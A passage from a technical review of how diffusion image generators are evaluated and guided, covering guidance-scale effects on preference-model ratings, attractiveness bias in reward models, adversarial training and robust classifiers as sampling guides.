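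These differences are large compared with those that researchers report as progress. On 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the average HPS v2 rating rose from 28.51 to 29.05 when γ increased from 5.5 to 8.9. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, moving from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.0 raised the average by only 0.2 to 0.3, depending on image style, so changing γ can affect the rating more than replacing the generator.

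The rise was slightly uneven. The average was 29.30 at γ = 15 but 28.80 at γ = 13.5, perhaps because the runs used different samplers.

Two evaluators, the LAION aesthetic predictor and PickScore, did not show the steady rise. The LAION predictor rates images without using the prompt, so a closer match to the prompt does not by itself raise the score. PickScore may have differed because its training pairs came from many guidance scales, which gave users a chance to reject overguided images. This explanation still needs a direct test, such as retraining HPS v2 on pairs from a wider range of scales.

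Images made at a higher guidance scale can partly deserve their higher ratings. *Guidance Matters* also used GenEval, an automated test of whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. Stable Diffusion XL passed 55.8% of the time at γ = 5.5 and 59.6% at γ = 14.1. As with CLIP guidance in GLIDE, stronger guidance made images match their prompts better, but the ratings may not have given enough weight to what it damaged.

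To separate the effect of color from that of the prompt, the researchers took 20 real COCO photographs and changed only their saturation. HPS v2's and ImageReward's ratings each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20, with no guidance involved. A sampler can therefore raise both ratings by increasing saturation alone.

ImageReward's average rating collapsed at high guidance scales in Jin and colleagues' tests. Those images were made in only ten sampling steps and probably broke down much more than the 50-step images in *Guidance Matters*. ImageReward seems able to detect such severe breakdown, but milder overguidance can still raise its rating.

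### Comparing methods at the same effective scale

If a higher scale raises the ratings, a new guidance method can look better than CFG just by pushing harder. *Guidance Matters* tests for this by working out how much of a method's push is ordinary CFG. Let d = ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ) be the direction in which CFG pushes, and let ε̃ be the noise prediction that the new method ends up using. The effective guidance scale is

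⟨ε̃ − ε̂(xₜ), d⟩/‖d‖²,

averaged over the sampling steps. Whatever is left of ε̃ − ε̂(xₜ) is perpendicular to d, and CFG could not produce it at any scale.

For example, suppose the predicted noise for two pixels is (0.2, 0.1) without the caption and (0.3, 0.1) with it, so their difference d is (0.1, 0). If a new method uses (1.0, 0.3), that differs from the prediction without the caption by (0.8, 0.2). This difference is 8d plus a perpendicular part of (0, 0.2), so the effective scale is 8. The fair comparison is with CFG at γ = 8, even if the method's nominal setting is 5.5.

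The researchers compared eight methods with CFG at γ = 5.5 and then with CFG at the matching effective scale. Seven of the methods were already published, including APG, which Sadat and colleagues developed to reduce oversaturation. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion XL on 3,200 prompts. A win rate is the share of prompts for which the method's image got a higher rating than the CFG image. The last two columns average the win rates under HPS v2, ImageReward, PickScore, the aesthetic predictor and the CLIP score.

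| Method | Effective scale | HPS v2, against γ = 5.5 | HPS v2, against matched CFG | Average, against γ = 5.5 | Average, against matched CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% | 61% | 53% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70% | 66% | 52% | 49% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68% | 65% | 53% | 51% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% | 56% | 48% |
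| FreeU | 7.4 | 63% | 50% | 47% | 42% |
| APG | 13.3 | 18% | 19% | 41% | 41% |

The researchers designed TDG to show how easy it is to get good ratings. It replaces about half the words of the prompt with blanks, computes a prediction for this weakened prompt, and pushes the sample away from both that prediction and the unconditional one. The researchers chose its settings by searching for the highest HPS v2 win rate. TDG then won 67% of comparisons with ordinary CFG, but 47% once CFG had the same effective scale. This is reward hacking, which means raising a learned rating while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. It required only a search over settings, not a gradient from HPS v2.

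The results for the published methods only partly support the paper's conclusion that most claimed improvements mirror a higher CFG scale. After matching, the HPS v2 win rate of Z-Sampling, which repeatedly denoises an image with guidance and adds noise back without it, fell 19 points to 72%. PAG and SEG, which push away from a deliberately disturbed version of the network's own prediction, lost very little because their effective scale was already close to 5.5. Five of the seven published methods still won at least 64% of comparisons under HPS v2, but only Z-Sampling was clearly ahead under the average of all five metrics.

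Matching the scale does not remove the evaluator's bias either. If the perpendicular part of a method's push also makes colors stronger, that may still raise its HPS v2 score. On COCO captions, Z-Sampling had a better HPS v2 score than matched CFG (29.56 versus 29.22) but a worse FID (17.32 versus 14.21), and neither metric is reliable enough to show which method is better.

APG is designed to prevent oversaturation, but HPS v2 rated its images below those of ordinary CFG for 82% of the prompts. A researcher who selected methods by HPS v2 would therefore discard it. *Guidance Matters* claims that these evaluators treat APG unfairly, but it reports no ratings by people, so the claim rests on the researchers' own inspection of the images. People might prefer the CFG images too. The paper cites psychological research in which people enjoyed more colorful images, and suggests that preference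 models learned to favor saturation from human choices.

### Biases that people share

When a preference model learns a taste from its annotators, asking more people the same question won't reveal a problem. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) studied such a case in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*.

Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, which they described as AI-generated although half of the faces were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their own "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated how attractive each face was. The researchers then looked only at the real photographs, which should differ little in fidelity. Participants tended to rank the more attractive of two real faces higher under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006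 for aesthetic preference), though the effect was weaker when the instruction mentioned fidelity. Because participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

This could affect public leaderboards, which compute Elo ratings from users' choices between the outputs of two models. Mannering and colleagues used the participants' rankings to simulate one. When they matched the less attractive real photographs against the more attractive generated faces, the generated faces led by about 124 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. When they matched the more attractive real photographs against the less attractive generated faces, the real ones led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The simulation used faces selected to show that a leaderboard could go wrong, so it doesn't measure how far off existing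 ones are.

Preference models showed the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces to change one attribute at a time, such as age, hair color or attractiveness, and measured how the ratings changed with the strength of the edit. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the ratings of PickScore (0.64), HPS v2.1 (0.68), HPS v3 (0.52) and a model called MPS (0.49). It was not among the top five for CLIP or the aesthetic predictor, neither of which learned from choices between generated images. Since several of the preference models started out as CLIP, the bias probably came from the human choices they learned from. Editing one attribute can change others, but HPS v3's ratings also correlated with attractiveness (0.35) on unedited photographs.

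Even if people like attractive faces, a model that predicts people's preferences should not favor them when the prompt asks for something else. Mannering and colleagues generated faces for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPS v2.1 rating. They measured attractiveness with a separate network trained on people's ratings of real photographs. For the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, the opposite of what the prompt asked for, while the HPS v2.1 rating rose from 0.284 to 0.348.

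The instructions given to HPS v2's annotators may have contributed to this. Wu and colleagues told them to rank an image with better aesthetics and fidelity first, even if another image matched the prompt better. They wanted to keep blurry or distorted images from winning on prompt match alone, but a model trained on such rankings can also learn to favor attractive images over ones that match the prompt better.

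ImageReward had a weaker correlation with attractiveness, 0.30, which disappeared when the model was given a detailed caption for each face. Its annotators ranked images by how well they matched the text, by fidelity and by harmlessness, after rating each image separately on qualities like these. Mannering and colleagues think this may have reduced the bias. GLIDE's human evaluators also judged photorealism and caption match separately, and a single question about preference would have hidden that CLIP guidance improved only one of them.

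Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct existing preference models. They predicted the attractiveness of each face and adjusted the preference rating as little as possible to make it nearly independent of that prediction. For faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the HPS v3 rating from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not test whether the correction still works when a sampler optimizes against the corrected rating. Preference models are usually tested on how often they predict people's choices, but that test would be misleading here because a corrected model could score worse precisely where the correction works.

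## Why robust classifiers have gradients that people can recognize

Mannering and colleagues proposed correcting the ratings of a finished evaluator. Another option is to train the evaluator from the start so that a small change to an image can't raise the image's rating much. Researchers developed this kind of training to defend classifiers against adversarial examples. As an unplanned side effect, when they changed an image to raise a robust classifier's rating for a class, the image began to look like that class, even without a generator to keep it plausible.

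### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead minimized the average of the worst loss that a small change to each image can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that change no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it.

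Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random allowed change to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has moved too far, return it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
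4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then train the network on the resulting image with its correct label.

With a limit of 0.03 and a step of 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and is pushed up five times ends at 0.53. If S instead limits the length of the whole change, the projection shrinks any longer change to the allowed length. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack takes only one step.

The defense depends on the strength of the attack used in training. To check the attack, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image. It ended at many different places, but with very similar losses and no outliers. Other attacks that use gradients are therefore unlikely to do much better, although rare weak points could still exist. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate under the PGD attack.

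### Changing an image to fit a class

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones.

They then ran PGD with a much higher limit on the length of the changes. For a subset of ImageNet, the limit rose from 1 in training to 40. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel color image, these lengths amount to about 0.7 and 26 gray levels per value. The images that fooled the ordinary network looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those that fooled the robust network often looked like members of another class, so people might well have classified them the same way the network did.

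Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate images. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian to the training photographs, drew a blurry starting image from it, and ran PGD to raise the robust classifier's rating for the class. On ImageNet, the resulting images contained recognizable features of their classes and had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then the best generator. But their FID was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN, which means that as a group they were much less like real photographs than BigGAN's images were. Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch between the two metrics by noting that their samples are "essentially adversarial examples", which often transfer to other networks and so get confident labels from Inception.

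The classifier that produced these images was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a classifier's gradient is for making images. Robustness doesn't guarantee that a classifier has learned the right features. Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, and some of the robust ones relied on the background. Following the gradient of such a classifier may turn a meadow into a savanna without changing the horse.

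### The same effect without an adversary

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the effect depends on adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

An average over such a wide neighborhood can't change quickly, so small changes to the input provably can't alter the predicted class. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest averaged class probabilities, any change that alters the prediction must have length at least (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)], where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this bound is 0.64.

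Kaur and colleagues trained their main network on images with random noise and never on adversarial examples. Recognizable features still appeared when they followed the smoothed gradient towards a class. Tsipras and colleagues had suspected that the effect came from the min-max optimization that adversarial training shares with GANs. Smoothing involves no min-max optimization, so that explanation is unlikely.

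The images often lacked overall coherence, and one solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes. Adding more noise made the images more coherent. At σ = 1 the procedure tended to produce a single object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object across the picture.

Kaur and colleagues usually averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. With only one copy, the images were a little less developed but still recognizable. Using one copy resembles classifier guidance, where the classifier is also trained on noisy images and its gradient is also taken at one noisy image per step. This may partly explain why Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier could steer towards recognizable corgis without being trained to resist attacks. If so, its gradient should be most useful early in sampling, when the noise is strong, and should become more like an ordinary classifier's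 as the noise fades.

In all of these studies, the evidence that people recognize the features comes mainly from the researchers' own inspection of example images. The two kinds of network differ so much in the published examples that a formal study would probably confirm the difference, but finer comparisons are less certain.

### Adding the same function to every logit

A classifier first computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

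p(i|x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that anyone can add the same function g(x) to every logit without affecting the result:

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = (e^g · exp(fᵢ)) / (e^g · Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)) = p(i|x).

Let g(x) be 1,000 times the dot product of the image with a picture of a teapot. The gradient of every logit, including the "corgi" logit, now looks like a teapot. But the probabilities for every image are unchanged, and so are the loss and the accuracy. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows how to modify a network to exploit this kind of weakness in methods that use logits to explain a classifier's decisions.

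Classifier guidance follows the gradient of log p(y|x), however, and the argument does not apply to it. That gradient is

∇ log p(i|x) = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ p(j|x) · ∇fⱼ.

Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to the first term. It also adds ∇g to the sum, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the two cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the gradients of the logits can be changed arbitrarily in this way without changing those of the loss.

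The argument also doesn't apply to preference models such as PickScore. Their softmax compares two images for one prompt, so adding a function of the image to the score would usually change the predicted choice. The added function would cancel only if it depended on the prompt alone, and then it would have no gradient with respect to the pixels.

Srinivas and Fleuret's appendix gives a second argument, which does affect log p(y|x). They add a tiny, high-frequency ripple, ε · sin(mx), to the loss, much like the one Sahu and colleagues later analyzed for guidance. The ripple changes the loss by up to ε, so this result is weaker than showing that the gradient can be arbitrary while the loss stays exactly the same.

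Later work tends not to separate the two arguments clearly. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret for the claim that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. It gives this as a reason to guide with robust classifiers, which *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) had proposed. The claim is exactly true of logit gradients, but guidance doesn't use them.

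Adversarial training doesn't determine the gradients of the logits either. Adding g changes neither the loss at any image nor the worst loss in any neighborhood, so a robust classifier's logits can have teapot gradients too. Even the ripple would raise the worst-case loss by no more than ε. Adversarial training does limit how much the loss can rise when an image moves by a given distance, which is closer to what matters for a sampler that takes steps of finite size. Randomized smoothing also flattens the ripple. Averaging sin(mx) over noise of width σ multiplies it by exp(−m²σ²/2), which is about 4 in a million for m = 10 and σ = 0.5.

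The training loss therefore can't explain why the logit gradients of real robust classifiers are recognizable. Something else about the networks or their training must favor such gradients.

### Logits as densities

The energy-based reading of classifiers treats each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalized density, so that p(x, i) is proportional to exp(fᵢ(x)). Bayes' rule then gives back the usual softmax, so this reading fits any classifier. Taking the logarithm of the softmax and rearranging gives

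fᵢ(x) = log p(i|x) + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

The second term is the logarithm of an implied density of images, up to a constant. Following a logit's gradient therefore means making the image both more typical of the class and more probable under this density. Ordinary training fits only the first term, and the function g changes only the second, so the loophole is the classifier's freedom to imply any density.

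Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients look meaningful when the implied density happens to resemble that of real images. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained one network with an extra loss term, score matching, that pushes the logit gradient towards the score of the real data. They trained another with a term that pushes the gradient away from that score, and a third with a term that penalizes the gradient's size. Starting from random inputs, they followed each network's logit gradient and checked how often a separate classifier recognized the intended class.

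| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Against score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The network trained against score matching classified real images better than the score-matched one, but its gradient was far less useful, which supports the density explanation. That explanation doesn't easily account for the last row, where the gradient penalty gave the best result even though it contains no information about the density of images. None of the generated images were realistic, and the separate classifier could have responded to patterns that people can't see.

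The ordinary network also assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its logit gradient is a poor guide to what a real image looks like. One remedy is to train the implied density directly. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes joint energy-based models, which do this by maximizing log p(x, y) instead of log p(y|x), leaving no free function g.

The energy-based reading may also explain why Kaur and colleagues' images looked better when they raised the logit than when they raised log p(y|x). If smoothing gives the network a reasonable implied density, the logit gradient would pull the image towards plausible pictures as well as towards the class. But there are simpler explanations. The gradient of log p(y|x) fades as the probability approaches 1, while the logit can keep rising, and Kaur and colleagues had only a biased estimate of the smoothed log-probability's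 gradient.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the effect to the features a classifier learns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labeled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust still helps an ordinary classifier, so ordinary training does not discourage its use.

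A toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues shows how much accuracy such features can add. The label y is 1 or −1. One feature matches it 95% of the time and is hard to change. Another 10,000 features each have a mean of 0.03y and a variance of 1. Their average predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy, because most of the noise cancels. But an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 against the label reverses the sign of every mean, and the accuracy drops to 0.1%. The paper proves that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this problem is at most 19% accurate under attack. Adversarial training produces a classifier that ignores the 10,000 weak features and is 95% accurate.

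Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in real photographs. They picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 image, made a tiny adversarial change so that an ordinary classifier assigned the image to that class, and relabeled it to match. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "ship", with no visible sign of a ship. A new network trained only on these images was 63.3% accurate on unaltered photographs with the correct labels, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong target, so a network that relied on the visible features would give wrong answers, and accuracy was still 43.7%.

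So at least some adversarial changes carry information about real classes. This also confirms a concern about Chao and colleagues' test, because a new classifier can learn a class from patterns that people can't see.

On this account, robust classifiers have recognizable gradients because training has removed the fragile features. The remaining ones respond only to larger changes, which people tend to notice. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) gives the same explanation. Ilyas and colleagues also worked it out for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ. The best classifier's gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ, which can be far from μ, the direction that separates the class means. Suppose μ = (1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. Then Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 20), which is 76 degrees away from μ, because the second coordinate has so little noise that a tiny change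 in it is strong evidence. Robust training replaces Σ with

½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the allowed change gets larger. At λ = 10 the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the angle falls to 49 degrees.

Two papers challenge this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are, arguing that truly useful features should also be enough for learning good general representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples are "bugs", blind spots of one particular network that use no features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and cite a case in which a network could learn nothing general from them. In guidance, a bug would probably be easier to detect than a non-robust feature, because a second network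 should not share the bug. Two networks trained on the same data are likely to share a non-robust feature, as the transfer to Inception in Santurkar and colleagues' experiment suggests.

### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) starts from the geometry of images. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and plausible images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, among them. From a photograph of a dog, for example, some directions lead along the manifold to other plausible images, such as the same dog with its head turned, but most lead off the manifold.

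For very small random noise, the share of the classifier's squared response that comes from the noise's off-manifold part provably equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If a gradient has a component of length 3 along the manifold and one of length 4 off it, both shares are 16/25, or 64%. A classifier that ignores off-manifold noise must therefore have a gradient that points along the manifold, towards other plausible images.

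The ideal classifier, which knows the true distribution of every class, has such a gradient:

∇ log p(i|x) = ∇ log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) · ∇ log p(x|j).

The sum on the right equals ∇ log p(x), so this is the same direction that CFG uses. Anything unrelated to the class cancels, such as a background that is equally common in cat and dog images.

Robust training in practice uses no information about where the manifold is, and it penalizes sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that it still removes sensitivity off the manifold first, because doing so doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell classes apart. This would also explain why the gradient penalty did so well in Srinivas and Fleuret's table without any information about density.

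They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, randomized smoothing and a gradient penalty. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it, provided an estimate of the manifold. To measure how recognizable a gradient was, they compared it with the score from a diffusion model, using a learned measure of visual similarity called LPIPS. All three methods went through the same three regimes as the robust training became stronger:

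- **Weak robustness.** The classifier is accurate but still responds strongly to off-manifold noise, and its gradient looks like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Sensitivity off the manifold has fallen below sensitivity along it, while accuracy is still good. The gradient is most similar to the diffusion model's score here.
- **Excessive robustness.** The classifier also stops responding to changes along the manifold. Accuracy drops steeply, and the gradient becomes less recognizable again.

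The decline in the last regime helps to separate the explanations. If gradients became recognizable only because training removed fragile features, we might expect stronger training to keep improving them, or at least not to make them worse. The decline makes more sense if a recognizable gradient has to match that of an ideal classifier, which is sensitive to real differences between classes. The most robust classifier is therefore not necessarily the best guide for a sampler.

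A further experiment put the letter "A" next to each handwritten digit as a distractor. The robust network was far less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger than for an ordinary network. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) had found that the logit gradients of ordinary networks can miss the part of an image that determines the class, while those of robust networks mostly highlight it.

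The evidence has some weak points. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that robust training removes off-manifold sensitivity first. LPIPS is itself a learned evaluator. They also measured the gradients of the logits, which the loss does not fully determine, whereas their formula for the ideal classifier concerns log p(i|x). So the experiments show that these networks have recognizable logit gradients, but the theory does not quite apply to those gradients.

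The off-manifold account also seems to conflict with Ilyas and colleagues' relabeling experiment. If adversarial changes pointed entirely off the manifold, real photographs would not vary in those directions, and a network that learned from the changes could not classify real photographs, but the network in the experiment did. The conflict may come from how Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an autoencoder that keeps 128 numbers discards most of the fine detail. A faint texture that goes with ships would count as "off-manifold" even though real photographs contain it. The two accounts may largely describe the same fragile directions and differ mainly on whether ignoring them reduces accuracy. The low accuracy of robust classifiers on ImageNet suggests that it does.

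The manifold explanation is useful in practice even if its details are uncertain. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses the internal features of robust ImageNet networks to measure distances between generated images. With this measure, the shortest path from one image to another favors visible, meaningful changes over fragile ones.

### From recognizable gradients to robustness

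Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse. They trained a classifier to have recognizable gradients, without showing it any adversarial examples, and then attacked it. Their loss adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy:

cross-entropy + λ · Σₜ [1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), g(x, t))].

The sum runs over all classes t, and g(x, t) is a target gradient that shows how the image x should change to look more like class t. The cosine compares only directions, so the term does not simply make the gradient smaller.

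Nobody knows the right target gradient, so they tried four sources. Three of them point from the image x towards a representative of class t, which is one arbitrary training image, the average image of the class, or the member of the class nearest to x. The fourth comes from a diffusion model:

g(x, t) = ∇ log p(xₙ|t) − ∇ log p(xₙ),

where xₙ is x with a medium amount of noise. With too little noise the two scores are nearly identical, and with too much the result has little to do with the image. This difference is the direction that CFG adds at each sampling step, and Ganz and colleagues used it as a lesson for a classifier.

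The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first on clean images and then under a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Clean | Total change up to 0.5 | Up to 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Target: nearest member | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
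| Target: difference of scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, total change | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, per value | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four targets made the classifier much more robust, and the diffusion model's worked best. Training with it came close to adversarial training for changes of limited total length, though with lower accuracy on clean images. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the allowed length to 1, it scored 30.4%, compared with 18.8% and 25.3% for the two adversarially trained networks. It also did better on a dataset with only 5,000 training images, where adversarial training is known to perform poorly. Giving the gradient term more weight made the gradients more recognizable and the classifier more robust.

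The crude targets make the result harder to interpret. They point towards one arbitrary photograph per class, which is a poor description of how people would turn a cat into a ship, yet they produced most of the gain. The direction from x to a fixed image r is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², so this target pushes the network towards picking the class whose photograph is closest. Such a classifier is hard to fool with a small change, whether or not people can recognize anything in its gradient. Training with smooth but meaningless pictures in place of the photographs would show how much of the robustness comes from the simplicity of this rule.

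The extra gain from the diffusion model's target is more informative about CFG. A classifier trained to imitate the CFG direction withstood attacks it hadn't been trained on, which suggests that this direction contains class features that small changes can't easily fake. The evidence is indirect because Ganz and colleagues attacked the classifier, not the generator, and used the direction only at medium noise and near real photographs. A sampler at a high guidance scale also follows it far from real photographs.

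## Robust classifiers as guides, and images made without a generator

A robust classifier can make recognizable images on its own, so it might also guide a diffusion model better than an ordinary classifier does. Kawar, Ganz and Elad tested this in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*. They kept Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional generator for 128-pixel ImageNet images and replaced only the classifier that guides it.

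### A robust guide for the same generator

The guide has to rate noisy images, so a robust classifier trained on clean photographs would not have worked. Kawar and colleagues took the design of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier and trained it from scratch on images with both random noise and an adversarial change:

1. Add Gaussian noise to a photograph, at a random strength.
2. Attack the noisy image with projected gradient descent, using at most 7 steps and a total change of length 0.5 or less.
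3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.
4. Train the classifier on the result with the correct label.

Attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the classifier at the start of training if they were not stopped early. The early stop lets the classifier train first on images it gets wrong without any attack, and the attacks become harder as it improves. A length of 0.5 is small, less than one gray level per color value if spread evenly over the image.

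The table compares the two guides at the scale that worked best for each.

| Guidance | s | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Guidance with the ordinary classifier lowered FID by 2.94, and making the classifier robust lowered it by only another 0.12. One likely reason is that the ordinary classifier was also trained on noisy images, which by itself makes gradients more recognizable.

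Kawar and colleagues also showed people 200 pairs of generated images, each pair with the same class and starting noise, and asked which image was "more realistic, and more aligned to the description". Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust guide, 32.4% favored the ordinary one, and the rest favored neither. If a tie counts as half a win, the robust guide won 54% of the time, a much smaller lead than CFG had over CLIP guidance in the GLIDE study. The question combined realism with class match, so the answers don't show which of the two improved.

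### Better gradients or a stronger push?

A larger guidance scale also raises precision and lowers recall. The survey can't rule out scale as the explanation, because it compared the robust guide at s = 1 only with the ordinary guide at s = 0.5. People who judge one pair at a time can't notice a loss of variety across the set, so they might also have preferred the ordinary guide at s = 1 to the same guide at s = 0.5.

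Using the same s for both would not be a fully fair test either, because adversarial training tends to make a classifier's gradients smaller, so the same s can give weaker guidance. Comparing recall at equal precision is better, and an appendix to the paper makes this possible.

| s | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
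| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

At a precision of 0.77, the two guides have almost the same recall. At 0.86, the robust guide has a recall of 0.47 and the ordinary one 0.37. Stronger guidance from the ordinary classifier would only move it further down its own columns, so a difference in guidance strength can't explain this gap. The robust gradient seems to be better, and its advantage is largest when guidance is strong.

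The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. Kawar and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves and tried several scales for each. The best FID was 7.58 with the robust guide and 7.62 with the ordinary one, compared with 7.67 without guidance. A difference of 0.04 could easily be chance, especially since they computed FID from only 10,000 images. But they also trained robust classifiers with 15 combinations of attack size and number of attack steps. At s = 0.25, 12 of the 15 gave a better FID than the ordinary classifier, two tied with it and one was worse. The three classifiers trained with the largest attacks had the worst average FID, which fits Srinivas and colleagues' finding that too much robustness makes gradients less recognizable.

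Some of the robust guide's advantage in FID and precision might also come from adversarial effects that transfer to the metrics. Kawar and colleagues argue that recognizable gradients can't be adversarial to the metrics, but Santurkar and colleagues thought that their own robust classifier's images had fooled Inception. A survey that compared the guides at equal precision would settle much of this.

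Robust guides remain in use. In late 2026, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* trained its guiding classifier against the same type of attack.

### Robust CLIP without a generator

In these experiments the generator corrected the image at every step, which can hide the faults of a poor gradient. Those faults are much easier to see without a generator.

Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, made CLIP robust by fine-tuning its image encoder. They changed each training image so that it matched its caption less well, then trained the encoder to restore the match. They kept the changes to about one gray level per color value because they wanted recognizable gradients without damaging what CLIP had learned.

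The method starts from a blurry 16 by 16 pixel pattern, enlarges it, and follows the robust CLIP's gradient for 1,000 steps. At each step, it averages the gradient over several randomly cropped and altered copies of the image. These alterations, called augmentations, make the evaluator harder to exploit, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops working when the image shifts.

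On COCO captions the images had an FID of 42.3, far worse than GLIDE's 12.2, but their CLIP score of 34.7 was the highest in the comparison. Ganz and Elad think the FID was worse because the method tends to produce colorful, cartoon-like pictures.

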